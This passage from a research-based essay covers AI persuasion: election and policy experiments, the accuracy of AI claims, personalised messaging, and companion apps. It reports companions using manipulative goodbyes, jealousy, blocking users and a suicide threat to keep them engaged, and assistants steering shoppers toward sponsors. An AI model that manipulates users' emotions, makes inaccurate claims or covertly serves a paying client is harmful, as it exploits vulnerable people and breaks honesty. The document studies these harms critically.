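Most of the claims were true. Of the 466,769 the team checked, 81% scored above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. The ratings came from a model with access to web search and agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when instructed to use information. It then made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

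If each of the 25 claims in the previous section's example had a 62% chance of being right, instead of 95%, nine or ten would be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a client combined every method that increased persuasion. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI partner would make about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation in the study.

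The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. This evidence is limited, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, however, false claims also added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of true ones and starts producing false ones. A client who asks only for evidence can therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally.

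Greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Training on earlier persuasive conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A developer or client that cared about accuracy might be able to improve it without giving up much influence.

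How to judge these results depends on what people were responding to. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Ethan Porter, who studies democracy and data at George Washington University, said that people evidently do not reject facts merely because they conflict with their beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies was also encouraged that evidence worked better than emotion or group loyalty, but added that people are swayed by "apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". This matters for autonomy because a participant persuaded by six invented statistics has used her judgement properly, but on bad material. By the definitions in the first section, she has not been rationally persuaded, even though it would feel to her as if she had. Rand adds that a case built only on accurate claims can still mislead by what it leaves out.

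### Harris, Trump and two other elections

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues tested candidate preferences in experiments that Nature published on the same day as the Science paper. They randomly assigned people to an AI partner that supported one side or the other, and measured their preferences on a 100-point scale before and after. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to stay respectful and factual, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two papers (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

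In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election, an AI chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of adverts that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The shifts were much bigger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections. Voters there who had opposed the candidate moved by around 10 points, which Rand described to Waldron as "a shockingly large effect".

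A likely reason for the gap between countries is that Americans had already heard years of argument about Trump and had little left to learn. Two other findings fit this explanation. The largest shift came when about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, a topic on which few voters can have had firm views. Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about a candidate's personality.

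When Lin's team forbade the model to use facts, it became much less persuasive. The model's claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the AI partners that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares this to social media, where studies have repeatedly found that right-wing users share more inaccurate material than left-wing users do. Lin's team had instructed the models to be truthful whichever candidate they supported, so a client cannot rely on such an instruction to keep its AI partner's claims accurate.

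Roughly a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later. In the British study, the figure was 36% to 42% for conversations with GPT-4o. A voter who talks to such a system four or five weeks before polling day would therefore keep less than half of the shift, while one who talks to it the day before might keep nearly all of it.

### Seven models and a campaign advert

Both 2025 papers compared AI with adverts at best indirectly, using results from earlier studies. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare them within a single experiment. They recruited 19,145 Americans for two experiments, in August and November 2025, and tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on two issues, the college fees described above and a rise in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Participants gave their views on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced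 to whether each person took the persuader's side. An effect of 20 points in this study therefore does mean that 20 more people in every hundred took that side.

On college fees, a video advert raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while conversations with the AI partners raised it by 20.3 points. Each of the four models in the first experiment raised support more than the advert did. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect from their own earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimate for the advert was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI.

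Anthropic's Claude models had the largest average effects in both experiments and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, although the margins of error overlapped in the second. The second experiment matched every participant with an AI partner that opposed their existing view. These conversations moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one on both issues. It is unclear whether the models argue better for liberal positions or whether conservatives in this sample were easier to persuade, because researchers cannot randomly assign people's starting opinions.

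### Why an instruction to use facts made GPT less persuasive

Chen's team gave half of the AI partners the same fact-based instructions that had worked best in the British study. The instructions made little difference overall. They raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and that of Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7, but GPT-5 fell from 20.4 to 11.0. The older GPT-4.1 had also done worse with them in the first experiment. Gemini's result depends on the measure. On the full five-point scale, the instructions helped Gemini in both experiments, along with Claude and Grok, so GPT was the only real exception.

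To find out why, the researchers used one model to suggest what distinguished the more persuasive conversations, and another to rate 4,790 conversations on the resulting ten strategies. Without the fact-based instructions, GPT-5 urged people unusually often to do something outside the chat, such as phoning their state representative, and asked many questions about their circumstances. With the instructions, its average rating for such questions dropped from 4.0 to 2.8 out of 5, while Claude's dropped only from 3.8 to 3.5. GPT-5 also made fewer appeals to moral values. The instructions seem to have led GPT-5 to recite evidence in place of strategies that had been working.

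The ratings partly support this account. Calls to action were associated with larger changes of opinion than any other strategy, whereas citing named sources and numbers had no clear relationship with opinion change. Rebutting the participant and hedging were both associated with smaller changes. But the AI partner may have suggested a phone call when a participant was already being persuaded, which would make the call to action a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which only an experiment that assigned the strategies at random could remove.

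Their finding conflicts with the earlier papers less than it first appears to. Models given the plain instructions still used facts, so the study compared some evidence with a lot of it, whereas Lin's team compared some evidence with none. A model forbidden to mention facts could also argue badly for many reasons. An AI partner probably needs evidence to persuade people, but too much may crowd out the listening and encouragement that also help.

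### Eight minutes against 43 seconds

The advert about college fees lasted 43 seconds, while the conversations could last up to 500 seconds. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the advert would contain about 110 words. The AI partner typically wrote more than five times as many, and the conversation had one and a half times the advert's effect. The advert may well have had more effect per second of attention.

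A campaign manager would probably ask instead how each affects a voter in its usual form. Adverts are short because few people would watch one for eight minutes, while a conversation can hold people for longer because it concerns their own opinions. For that question the comparison is fair, because the extra time is part of what the AI partner offers. It is still unfair in another respect, because participants were paid to take the survey, whereas a real campaign would have to persuade voters to talk for eight minutes.

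The study also used only one advert per issue, and a better advert might have closed the gap. To test whether conversation itself is the advantage, researchers would need to compare the AI partner with a written argument of equal length and with a trained canvasser given the same eight minutes.

### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, rather than the stated opinions measured in the studies above. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI partners argued for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and accept updates from the organisation. The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised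 the share of participants who completed these steps by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

The fact-based instructions were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, though they still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies, including emotion, appeals to identity and help with planning the next step, raised it by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between how much a strategy changed opinions and how much it increased signing, but with so few strategies, and such similar results on signing, they could have missed a modest one.

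Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Campaigns make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and turning out supporters. Studies that measure only opinion could miss much of what an AI partner might do in an election, because a candidate gains no vote from a supporter who stays at home. However, signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes only a minute or two, and voting takes much more effort, so the petition result may not extend to turnout.

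### From 100,000 texts to changed votes

Even when conversations are very persuasive, they may change few votes if few people take part. The table below is for a campaign that texts 100,000 voters. It uses the reply rates that Vector Political gave NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) and Vector's rates for long conversations of ten texts or more. The first column combines Subtext's lower reply rate with the lower of Vector's rates for long conversations. The closest figure for the effect of a conversation comes from News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, in which Rand says that about one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention.

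| | Subtext's reply rate | Vector's lower rates | Vector's upper rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People texted | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who reply | 2,000 (2%) | 5,000 (5%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Long conversations | 200 (10%) | 500 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Changed intentions (1 in 25) | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| Still changed a month later (one-third) | 3 | 7 | 27 |

These numbers depend on the assumptions that each text goes to a different person, that the sellers' rates are accurate and hold for other campaigns, and that only conversations of ten texts or more change anyone's mind. They also require that people who choose to chat with a campaign are as open to persuasion as people whom researchers pay to chat, and that the campaign's AI is as good as the one in the experiment. The remaining assumptions are that changed intentions fade at the same rate as opinions on the 100-point scale, that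 everyone who still intends to switch does so in the polling booth, and that the other side does not respond.

Some of these assumptions could be too strict. Lin's participants exchanged only three rounds of messages, so shorter conversations may work too. If every person who replied had a full conversation, the upper case would give 400 changed intentions at first, or 1,000 at the rate of one in ten that Rand gave for Canada and Poland. But many replies are requests to stop, so the true figure must be well below that. Some of these voters would also switch from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by two votes instead of one.

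If each of the roughly 10,000 replies to Defend Our Courts in Wisconsin had led to a full conversation, and those conversations had been as persuasive as the ones measured in the United States, about 400 people would have changed their voting intentions. About 130 of them would still have held their new intentions a month later. A shift of that size could decide only a very close race.

An advert can change more votes than a texting campaign even if its effect on each person is far weaker. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. If an advert reaches all 100,000 people and changes the votes of just 0.1% of them, it changes 100 votes, more than the 80 in the most favourable column of the table. For a texting campaign, getting people to talk therefore matters far more than making the AI slightly more persuasive. This would be different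 for an assistant that people already consult every day, because they wouldn't need to be persuaded to reply.

### The dispute over elections

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks the fear of AI swinging elections is misplaced. He accepts that the models can persuade people but doubts that they will in practice, because political messages compete for very little attention and people tend to avoid or discount those they dislike. Researchers paid the participants in the British study to talk to the models, and he sees no guarantee that anyone would do so unpaid. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news organisations will erode public trust.

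The researchers concede much of this. Rand calls getting people to engage "a high bar to clear", and Hackenburg's team describe it as perhaps the most important limit on their results. Their participants could collect the fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation worth continuing. However, they had signed up to take surveys and had already set the time aside, unlike a voter who gets a text while cooking dinner.

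The experiments may also have understated the effect, because participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Forewarned people might resist harder than those who take the AI for a neutral helper. But knowing that they were in a university study could equally have made participants more trusting, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

The fading of persuasive effects is a weaker objection than it may seem, because a campaign can hold its conversations close to the election and write again to anyone who has already replied. Fading would matter greatly for a campaign that held its conversations months earlier. The month-long follow-ups rule out the possibility that participants were only briefly agreeing out of politeness to the researchers.

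Opposing campaigns make the effect on an election result harder to predict. Each experiment gave a person one side of the case, but real voters hear both, and two equally persuasive AI models might largely cancel each other out. One party could still gain an advantage if it used AI much more than the other, or if AI worked better for its side. Both are possible. NPR reports that Republicans have adopted AI faster, but in the American experiments the models moved people less towards Trump, and less towards conservative positions, than in the opposite direction. Republicans may therefore gain less from each conversation.

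The sceptics' case is strongest for presidential elections, where most voters made up their minds long ago and both sides spend enormous sums. It is weaker for a ballot question, a primary or a race for a state court. Voters in these contests often know little about the choice and hear few rival messages, and a few hundred votes are more likely to matter.

The figures that vendors gave NPR before the 2026 midterms count texts and conversations, so they don't show whether the texting affected voters. A campaign could learn much more at little cost by leaving a random tenth of its list out of the AI texting. American voter files record who voted, so the campaign could compare turnout in the two groups after the election. To find out whom people voted for, it would have to survey both groups, including everyone it had texted, whether or not they replied. Comparing people who replied with people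 who didn't would mostly show that those who like a candidate are more willing to chat with the candidate's AI.

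## Emotional targeting and persuasion through attachment

The AI partners in the political experiments relied mostly on factual claims, and personal information about the participants added little to their effect. A client can also tailor a message to someone's character or mood, or deliver it through an AI that the person has grown fond of. Companies already collect the kind of data such tailoring would need, and people already form bonds with companion apps. It is less clear how much more persuasive either method makes a client's message.

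### From a late-night remark to the next message

The bank that sold Mara a savings bond used a five-step process, and each step can go wrong. Its software collected her old remark about running out of money and a record of her late visit to the pension forecast. It inferred that she was anxious, chose a message about inflation, and recorded that she asked two questions and then bought the bond. It could then adjust the next message to her or to customers who resemble her.

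Chat data may not describe the person at all. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 155 chat histories donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They set aside 41 because they consisted entirely of role-play. A character's despair in role-play may not be the user's own, so software that took it literally could target someone who felt fine.

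Lasting traits, such as extraversion, should be easier to infer than moods. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) cites research that estimates personality from Facebook likes, profile pictures and card spending, which leave a long record. A mood may pass within the hour, so the software has to identify it correctly while it lasts. It could be wrong about Mara, who might have opened her pension forecast only because she needed the figure for a form.

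Even a correct inference about someone's personality can produce a poor message. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it included the traits one after another instead of combining them, so the researchers based each advert on a single trait.

The response is also hard to interpret. Mara might have bought the bond anyway, and the bank could find out only by comparing her with similar customers who received no message or received it at a random hour. Replies can be even more misleading than sales, because people reply out of irritation or politeness as well as interest.

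Adjustment builds on all these mistakes, but it can also make them matter less to the client. Software that keeps the messages that sell could end up sending Mara late-night warnings about poverty in old age even if everything it had recorded about her personality was wrong. Inaccurate mood-reading therefore does little to protect the people targeted.

### What Meta does with chatbot conversations

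In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny points out that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant. He adds that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal things that would help an advertiser.

At least one very large company now uses such conversations for advertising. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the posts, videos and adverts they see. Meta says more than a billion people use Meta AI each month. They can adjust their advert settings but cannot opt out of this use of their conversations (Nusca, 2025), although Meta automatically excludes the content of some conversations. Instagram's revised privacy policy covers what users tell Meta's AI about other people as well as about themselves (Naidu, 2025).

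None of this shows that Meta infers moods or waits until people are anxious to show them adverts. Showing someone an advert for a tent because they asked about campsites doesn't require knowing how they feel. The chatbot itself doesn't have to persuade anyone either, since the advert appears later, on a different screen. But a person who describes a debt or a divorce to get advice has also provided information that can be used to persuade them, and they may not connect the conversation with the advert that follows.

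### Tests of tailored messages

Matz and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT write adverts and appeals for particular kinds of people, and tested them on 1,788 participants across seven small studies. They asked for one iPhone advert aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", for example, and another for someone reserved and quiet. Extraverts preferred the first. People high in openness to new experiences also preferred the advert written for them, but matching adverts to agreeableness, another standard personality trait, made no difference in any of the studies that tested it.

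Matching an advert to someone's personality affected their opinion of the advert more consistently than the price they would pay. In one study, participants who were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts. A stricter study showed each person only one of the phone adverts. People still rated a matching advert as more effective, but there was no clear difference in what they would pay.

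*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured support for policies instead. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages for 8,587 Americans. Some people got a generic message, some got one tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as age, religion and party, and some got one tailored to false facts. Compared with no message, the generic version raised support by 6.2 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance, and using more facts did not help.

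Wrongly tailored messages did about three points worse than the generic message. If a better system gained one point whenever its facts were right and lost three whenever they were wrong, it would have to be right more than three-quarters of the time for tailoring to beat the generic message on average.

Personal details might be more useful for persuasion in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants held ten-minute debates with either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view were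 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

That widely quoted 81% mixes two differences, because it compares an AI that had personal information with humans who did not. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without that information. The original article reported a significant advantage for personalisation, but this rested on a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, put the increase in odds at 48.7%. The margin of error runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so personal information may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

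*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used an invented issue so that none of its 407 British participants could already have an opinion on it. They read about Harborview, a fictional city where experts wanted money set aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. Some participants got explanations built around their own job, studies or hobbies, and some got a warm version with greetings, praise and emojis.

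The plain assistant, which used neither personal references nor warmth, persuaded people most, though an assistant with both did about as well. Adding either personal references or warmth alone weakened the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about seven points out of 100. People's decisions hardly differed between versions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. The personal references also made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the argument. The separate effects of personal references and warmth were no longer clear after adjustment for length and readability.

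### Why the results conflict

These researchers all use the word "personalisation", but they tested different things.

| Study | What the AI used | Main comparison | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One trait, moral value or similar characteristic | Mostly messages written for other kinds of people | Mostly ratings of the message | Yes, for some traits |
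| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | A generic message | Support for a policy | No clear benefit |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Agreement after a debate | Possibly, but too uncertain to say |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job, studies or hobbies | The same arguments without personal references | Confidence in experts, and a decision | No, and alone it reduced persuasion |

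Much of the conflict may be explained by what each study compared tailored messages with. Among extraverts, an advert written for extraverts can do better than one written for introverts without doing better than a good generic advert. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly tailored messages on support for NATO did far better than wrongly tailored ones (5.6 points against 1.0) but worse than the generic message (8.4). This cannot be the whole explanation, because Matz and colleagues used generic adverts as the comparison in their last study and count it as further evidence for personalisation.

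People can like an advert that suits them and still not buy anything, so outcomes matter as well as ratings. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* relied on ratings, with British readers finding real Facebook adverts more persuasive when these matched their own level of openness, a personality trait. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that a warning did not remove this kind of advantage.

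Tailoring can change the reasons a message gives or only how it presents them. Yazan and colleagues deliberately kept the counterarguments the same for everyone. Comparing a flood budget to a company's reserve fund may help an accountant follow the point, but it gives her no new reason to accept it. An AI that learns she rents a ground-floor flat by the river could offer a reason that applies to her but not to her upstairs neighbour.

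Even the "unpersonalised" AI adapts to the person to some extent during a conversation. GPT-4 answered each debater's own arguments whether or not it knew their age or party. Salvi and colleagues therefore tested how much background facts add to an AI that is already adapting, so a small effect would not be surprising. Age and party may also be poor guides to what someone cares about. Teeny thinks demographic data is often too broad to be useful, and expects data on values and preferences to be more useful.

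Counting the persuasion strategies used in conversations after the fact can also mislead researchers about which ones work. Yazan and colleagues point out that in three of the election experiments by Hause Lin's team, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in this kind of analysis. A fourth experiment included a group that received no personalised answers, and personalisation made no significant difference.

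Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one style of prompt, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they say they expect later experiments to find advantages to personalisation. For now, tailoring a message to a few demographic facts seems to add little to a good general argument, while matching an advert to personality can make people like it more. None of the four studies in the table tested inferring a person's passing mood or choosing when to send a message, so they provide little evidence about the kind of targeting used on Mara at twenty to midnight.

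### What companion apps say to a goodbye

A companion app can time a message without sophisticated mood-reading, because some users say goodbye when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that, in three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, and in more than half of the longest ones in some sets. Many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts or extras, so longer use can increase their income.

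The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 chats per app, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. They classified 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 27% of Character.ai's, 14% of Chai's and none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. These figures come from short scripted chats with a model, so long-standing users may get different replies.

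To measure the effect on people, the team built a companion, Jessie, and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the apps. They could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table leaves out a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which the experiments did not include.

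| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages from the participant | Further time in the chat | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
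| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The researchers calculated increases of up to 14 times, but the baseline was close to zero, and the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One offered to talk again after eight that evening, although Jessie had just "grabbed" the participant's arm. A company that counted only messages and minutes would record these exchanges as engagement.

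However, these experiments are weak evidence about attachment. Guilt, which one would expect between friends, had no measurable role. In a follow-up with another 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Most people would ask "What is it?" if a stranger said they had one more thing to tell them. The experiments show that a well-timed message can delay someone's exit even without attachment.

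The hint is a particular problem because it worked best and caused no detectable backlash. Begging and grabbing made readers want to quit the app and warn others about it, so a company has some reason to avoid them. Software that learned from both engagement and complaints would probably keep using the hint.

### Companions that resist a break-up

Real attachments take longer to form than a 15-minute study allows. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and Nguyen and colleagues describe similar reactions when the companion app Soulmate shut down. But earlier research by De Freitas and co-authors found that AI companions ease loneliness, mainly because users feel heard.

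For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she truly loved it, even after she assured it that she did. Another woman's companion acted jealous of her boyfriend and sent her notifications while she was visiting him. When a third woman tried to end her relationship with a possessive companion, it threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her even though she knew the companion was not a real person.

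Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. They argue that companies design companions to keep users. The profit motive makes this plausible, but interviews with users cannot show what the designers intended. Another user had created the companion that made the threat and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the model may have been playing that role. The woman's fear was the same either way, and the company could have prevented the threat.

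A sample of sixteen volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, also can't show how common any of this is. Nguyen and colleagues give some idea, using the 114 conversations left after they removed role-play. They distinguish ordinary reliance on an AI for comfort from overreliance, which is compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens someone's ability to decide for themselves. Behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63% of conversations, but visible harm in only 11%. People who donate their chats may differ from other users, and transcripts would miss some harm. Still, the gap between the two figures is a good reason not to treat every sign of dependence as harm.

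### When the companion has something to sell

The evidence so far is about keeping people engaged. De Freitas and colleagues measured how many minutes users stayed after saying goodbye and how many messages and words they sent. They did not test whether an AI companion could sell another company's product or win a vote. Claims that attachment makes people buy or vote as a client wishes therefore go beyond these findings.

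Two of Chen and Hiniker's interviews come closer. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages, after which she had to pay for more, so her attachment made money for the app itself. Another woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, claiming to have eaten there on a business trip with colleagues, and she later found the place. Nothing suggests that anyone had paid for the recommendation, but the exchange shows how naturally a paid one could fit into such a conversation, much like the hypothetical restaurant example in *Artificial Influence*.

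A companion's paid recommendation would be harder for the user to spot than a plea not to leave. Someone whose companion begs her to stay can at least see the attempt to get more of her time. If it mentions a restaurant or expresses feelings about a candidate, she has no comparable clue that someone paid for the remark. The recommendation may also be harder to refuse than an advert is to ignore. A person who has spent months reassuring a companion that seems easily hurt may not want to dismiss the candidate it favours, and people in the Jessie experiment were polite to software they had used for only 15 minutes.

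Attachment to an AI companion may not carry over so easily into trust in its advice. People may confide in a companion about their loneliness and still doubt its judgment on pensions. In the Harborview experiment, participants who trusted the assistant's competence were more persuaded by it, while those who trusted it emotionally were less persuaded. This is only a correlation, and the experiment measured trust after the conversation, but it counts against the idea that affection for an AI makes all its advice persuasive. Obvious selling could also damage the relationship on which the company's income depends, so a careful client would probably prefer rare, casual mentions.

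For a campaign, the main attraction may be access, since companion users already come back by choice.

To test directly whether attachment to an AI companion makes its recommendations more persuasive, researchers could randomly assign long-standing users to receive the same recommendation from either their own companion or an unfamiliar assistant, and record what they buy. The unfamiliar assistant is needed to separate the effect of the attachment from that of the recommendation itself. Participants would have to consent beforehand to hidden promotions at some point during the study, and the researchers would have to reveal the promotions afterwards.

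### Grief, fear and the decision at hand

Persuaders have good reasons to appeal to emotion. People who stay completely calm after a flood warning have probably not understood it, and voters may rightly be angry when a candidate describes the closure of a maternity ward. Noggle's early account of manipulation allows for such appeals because its test is whether an emotion suits the situation. Fear in proportion to a real danger can help someone take it as seriously as they should. A rule against all emotional appeals would also favour whoever benefits from public indifference.

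An emotion can be fully justified, though, and still be a bad guide to a particular choice, so the relevant question is whether it fits the decision. Suppose a man's wife died on Sunday. On Tuesday night he tells his companion app that he cannot bear the silence in the house, and it offers him a plan with voice calls for £300 a year. His grief fits his loss, but it doesn't help him judge whether the plan is worth £300, and it makes him less likely to consider the question.

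The company could reply that he is lonely and that voice calls might help. That may be true, and it would be wrong to assume that grieving people cannot judge what comforts them. But if the plan is good for him, it will still be good in two weeks, and the company could offer him the calls free until then. If he would accept the offer only on Tuesday night, the company is relying on his emotional state to persuade him.

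Waiting for a calmer moment is not always right. A message about quitting smoking is most useful during a craving, which is also when a cigarette is easiest to sell. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, use a similar example to distinguish what people want now from what they want on reflection. They hypothesize that companions built to satisfy immediate wishes may reduce people's autonomy, and leave this for others to test. A smoker who has asked for help with cravings, like the alcoholic in Sunstein's example, has chosen the goal himself.

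The widower's case also shows why a list of vulnerable groups would miss many people at risk. He may negotiate well at other times. Bereavement, debt, illness or several sleepless nights can leave almost anyone less able to weigh an offer, and most people recover. Philosophers and psychologists call this situational vulnerability. It can come and go within a single relationship with an AI. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, fewer than one in ten of the users' messages contained signs of overreliance.

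An AI partner is well placed to notice such periods because people tell it about them. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available models could recognise 12 of 14 kinds of overreliant behaviour reasonably well in at least one set-up, although examples of some kinds came from so few users that the result may not hold elsewhere. They propose using this detection to trigger help that increases as the signs accumulate. The widower's app could use the same detection to hold back the £300 offer or to time it for Tuesday night.

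## Assistants that promote someone else's product or candidate

Campaigns that text voters struggle to get replies, but people open an assistant such as ChatGPT on their own when they want advice. Advertisers value those moments, and a company that sells access to them has to please both the people who ask for advice and the businesses that want to influence it.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a cheap replacement for her broken coffee maker. She wants the machine that suits her best, while a manufacturer that pays the assistant's operator wants her to buy one of its own. These aims conflict when a rival's machine would suit her better, because the operator may then earn more by giving her worse advice. Salespeople on commission face the same conflict, but their customers usually know they are dealing with a seller. The assistant may have helped her with a tax form and a recipe that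 morning without trying to sell her anything, so she has little reason to become wary when she asks about coffee makers.

A conflict can arise even if no advertiser pays. Qiu and Mei (2026) point out in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that a platform may favour its own products, and that outsiders may plant text that changes what the model recommends. The shopper could end up with the same coffee maker in each case, but Qiu and Mei think the remedies differ: disclosure for paid adverts, competition law for self-preference, and better security against outsiders.

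### From a labelled advert to a changed wish

A sponsor can influence the shopper at four levels, each harder to notice than the last. At the first level, a labelled advert appears beside the assistant's answer. She can ignore the advert, and it does not change the answer.

At the second level, the sponsor influences the order of the options or the default. The assistant describes five machines fairly but lists the sponsor's first, or puts it in the customer's basket unless she picks another. Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges of this kind, but here a business with something to sell has chosen the direction.

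The third level is the wording. The assistant calls the sponsor's machine a joy to use and mentions that a rival's is noisy. Both remarks may be true, but the assistant leaves out that the sponsor's machine is noisy too.

A sponsor can use an assistant to change what a user wants. For example, a user asks for a cheap filter coffee machine, but over several weeks the assistant keeps bringing up café-quality espresso, and she starts to want an espresso machine. Even an honest ranking of espresso machines would then serve the sponsor that makes them.

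Qiu and Mei use a similar four-part scheme, running from product mentions to long-term preferences, and define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product chosen, with the sponsor's intervention) − P(product chosen, without it)

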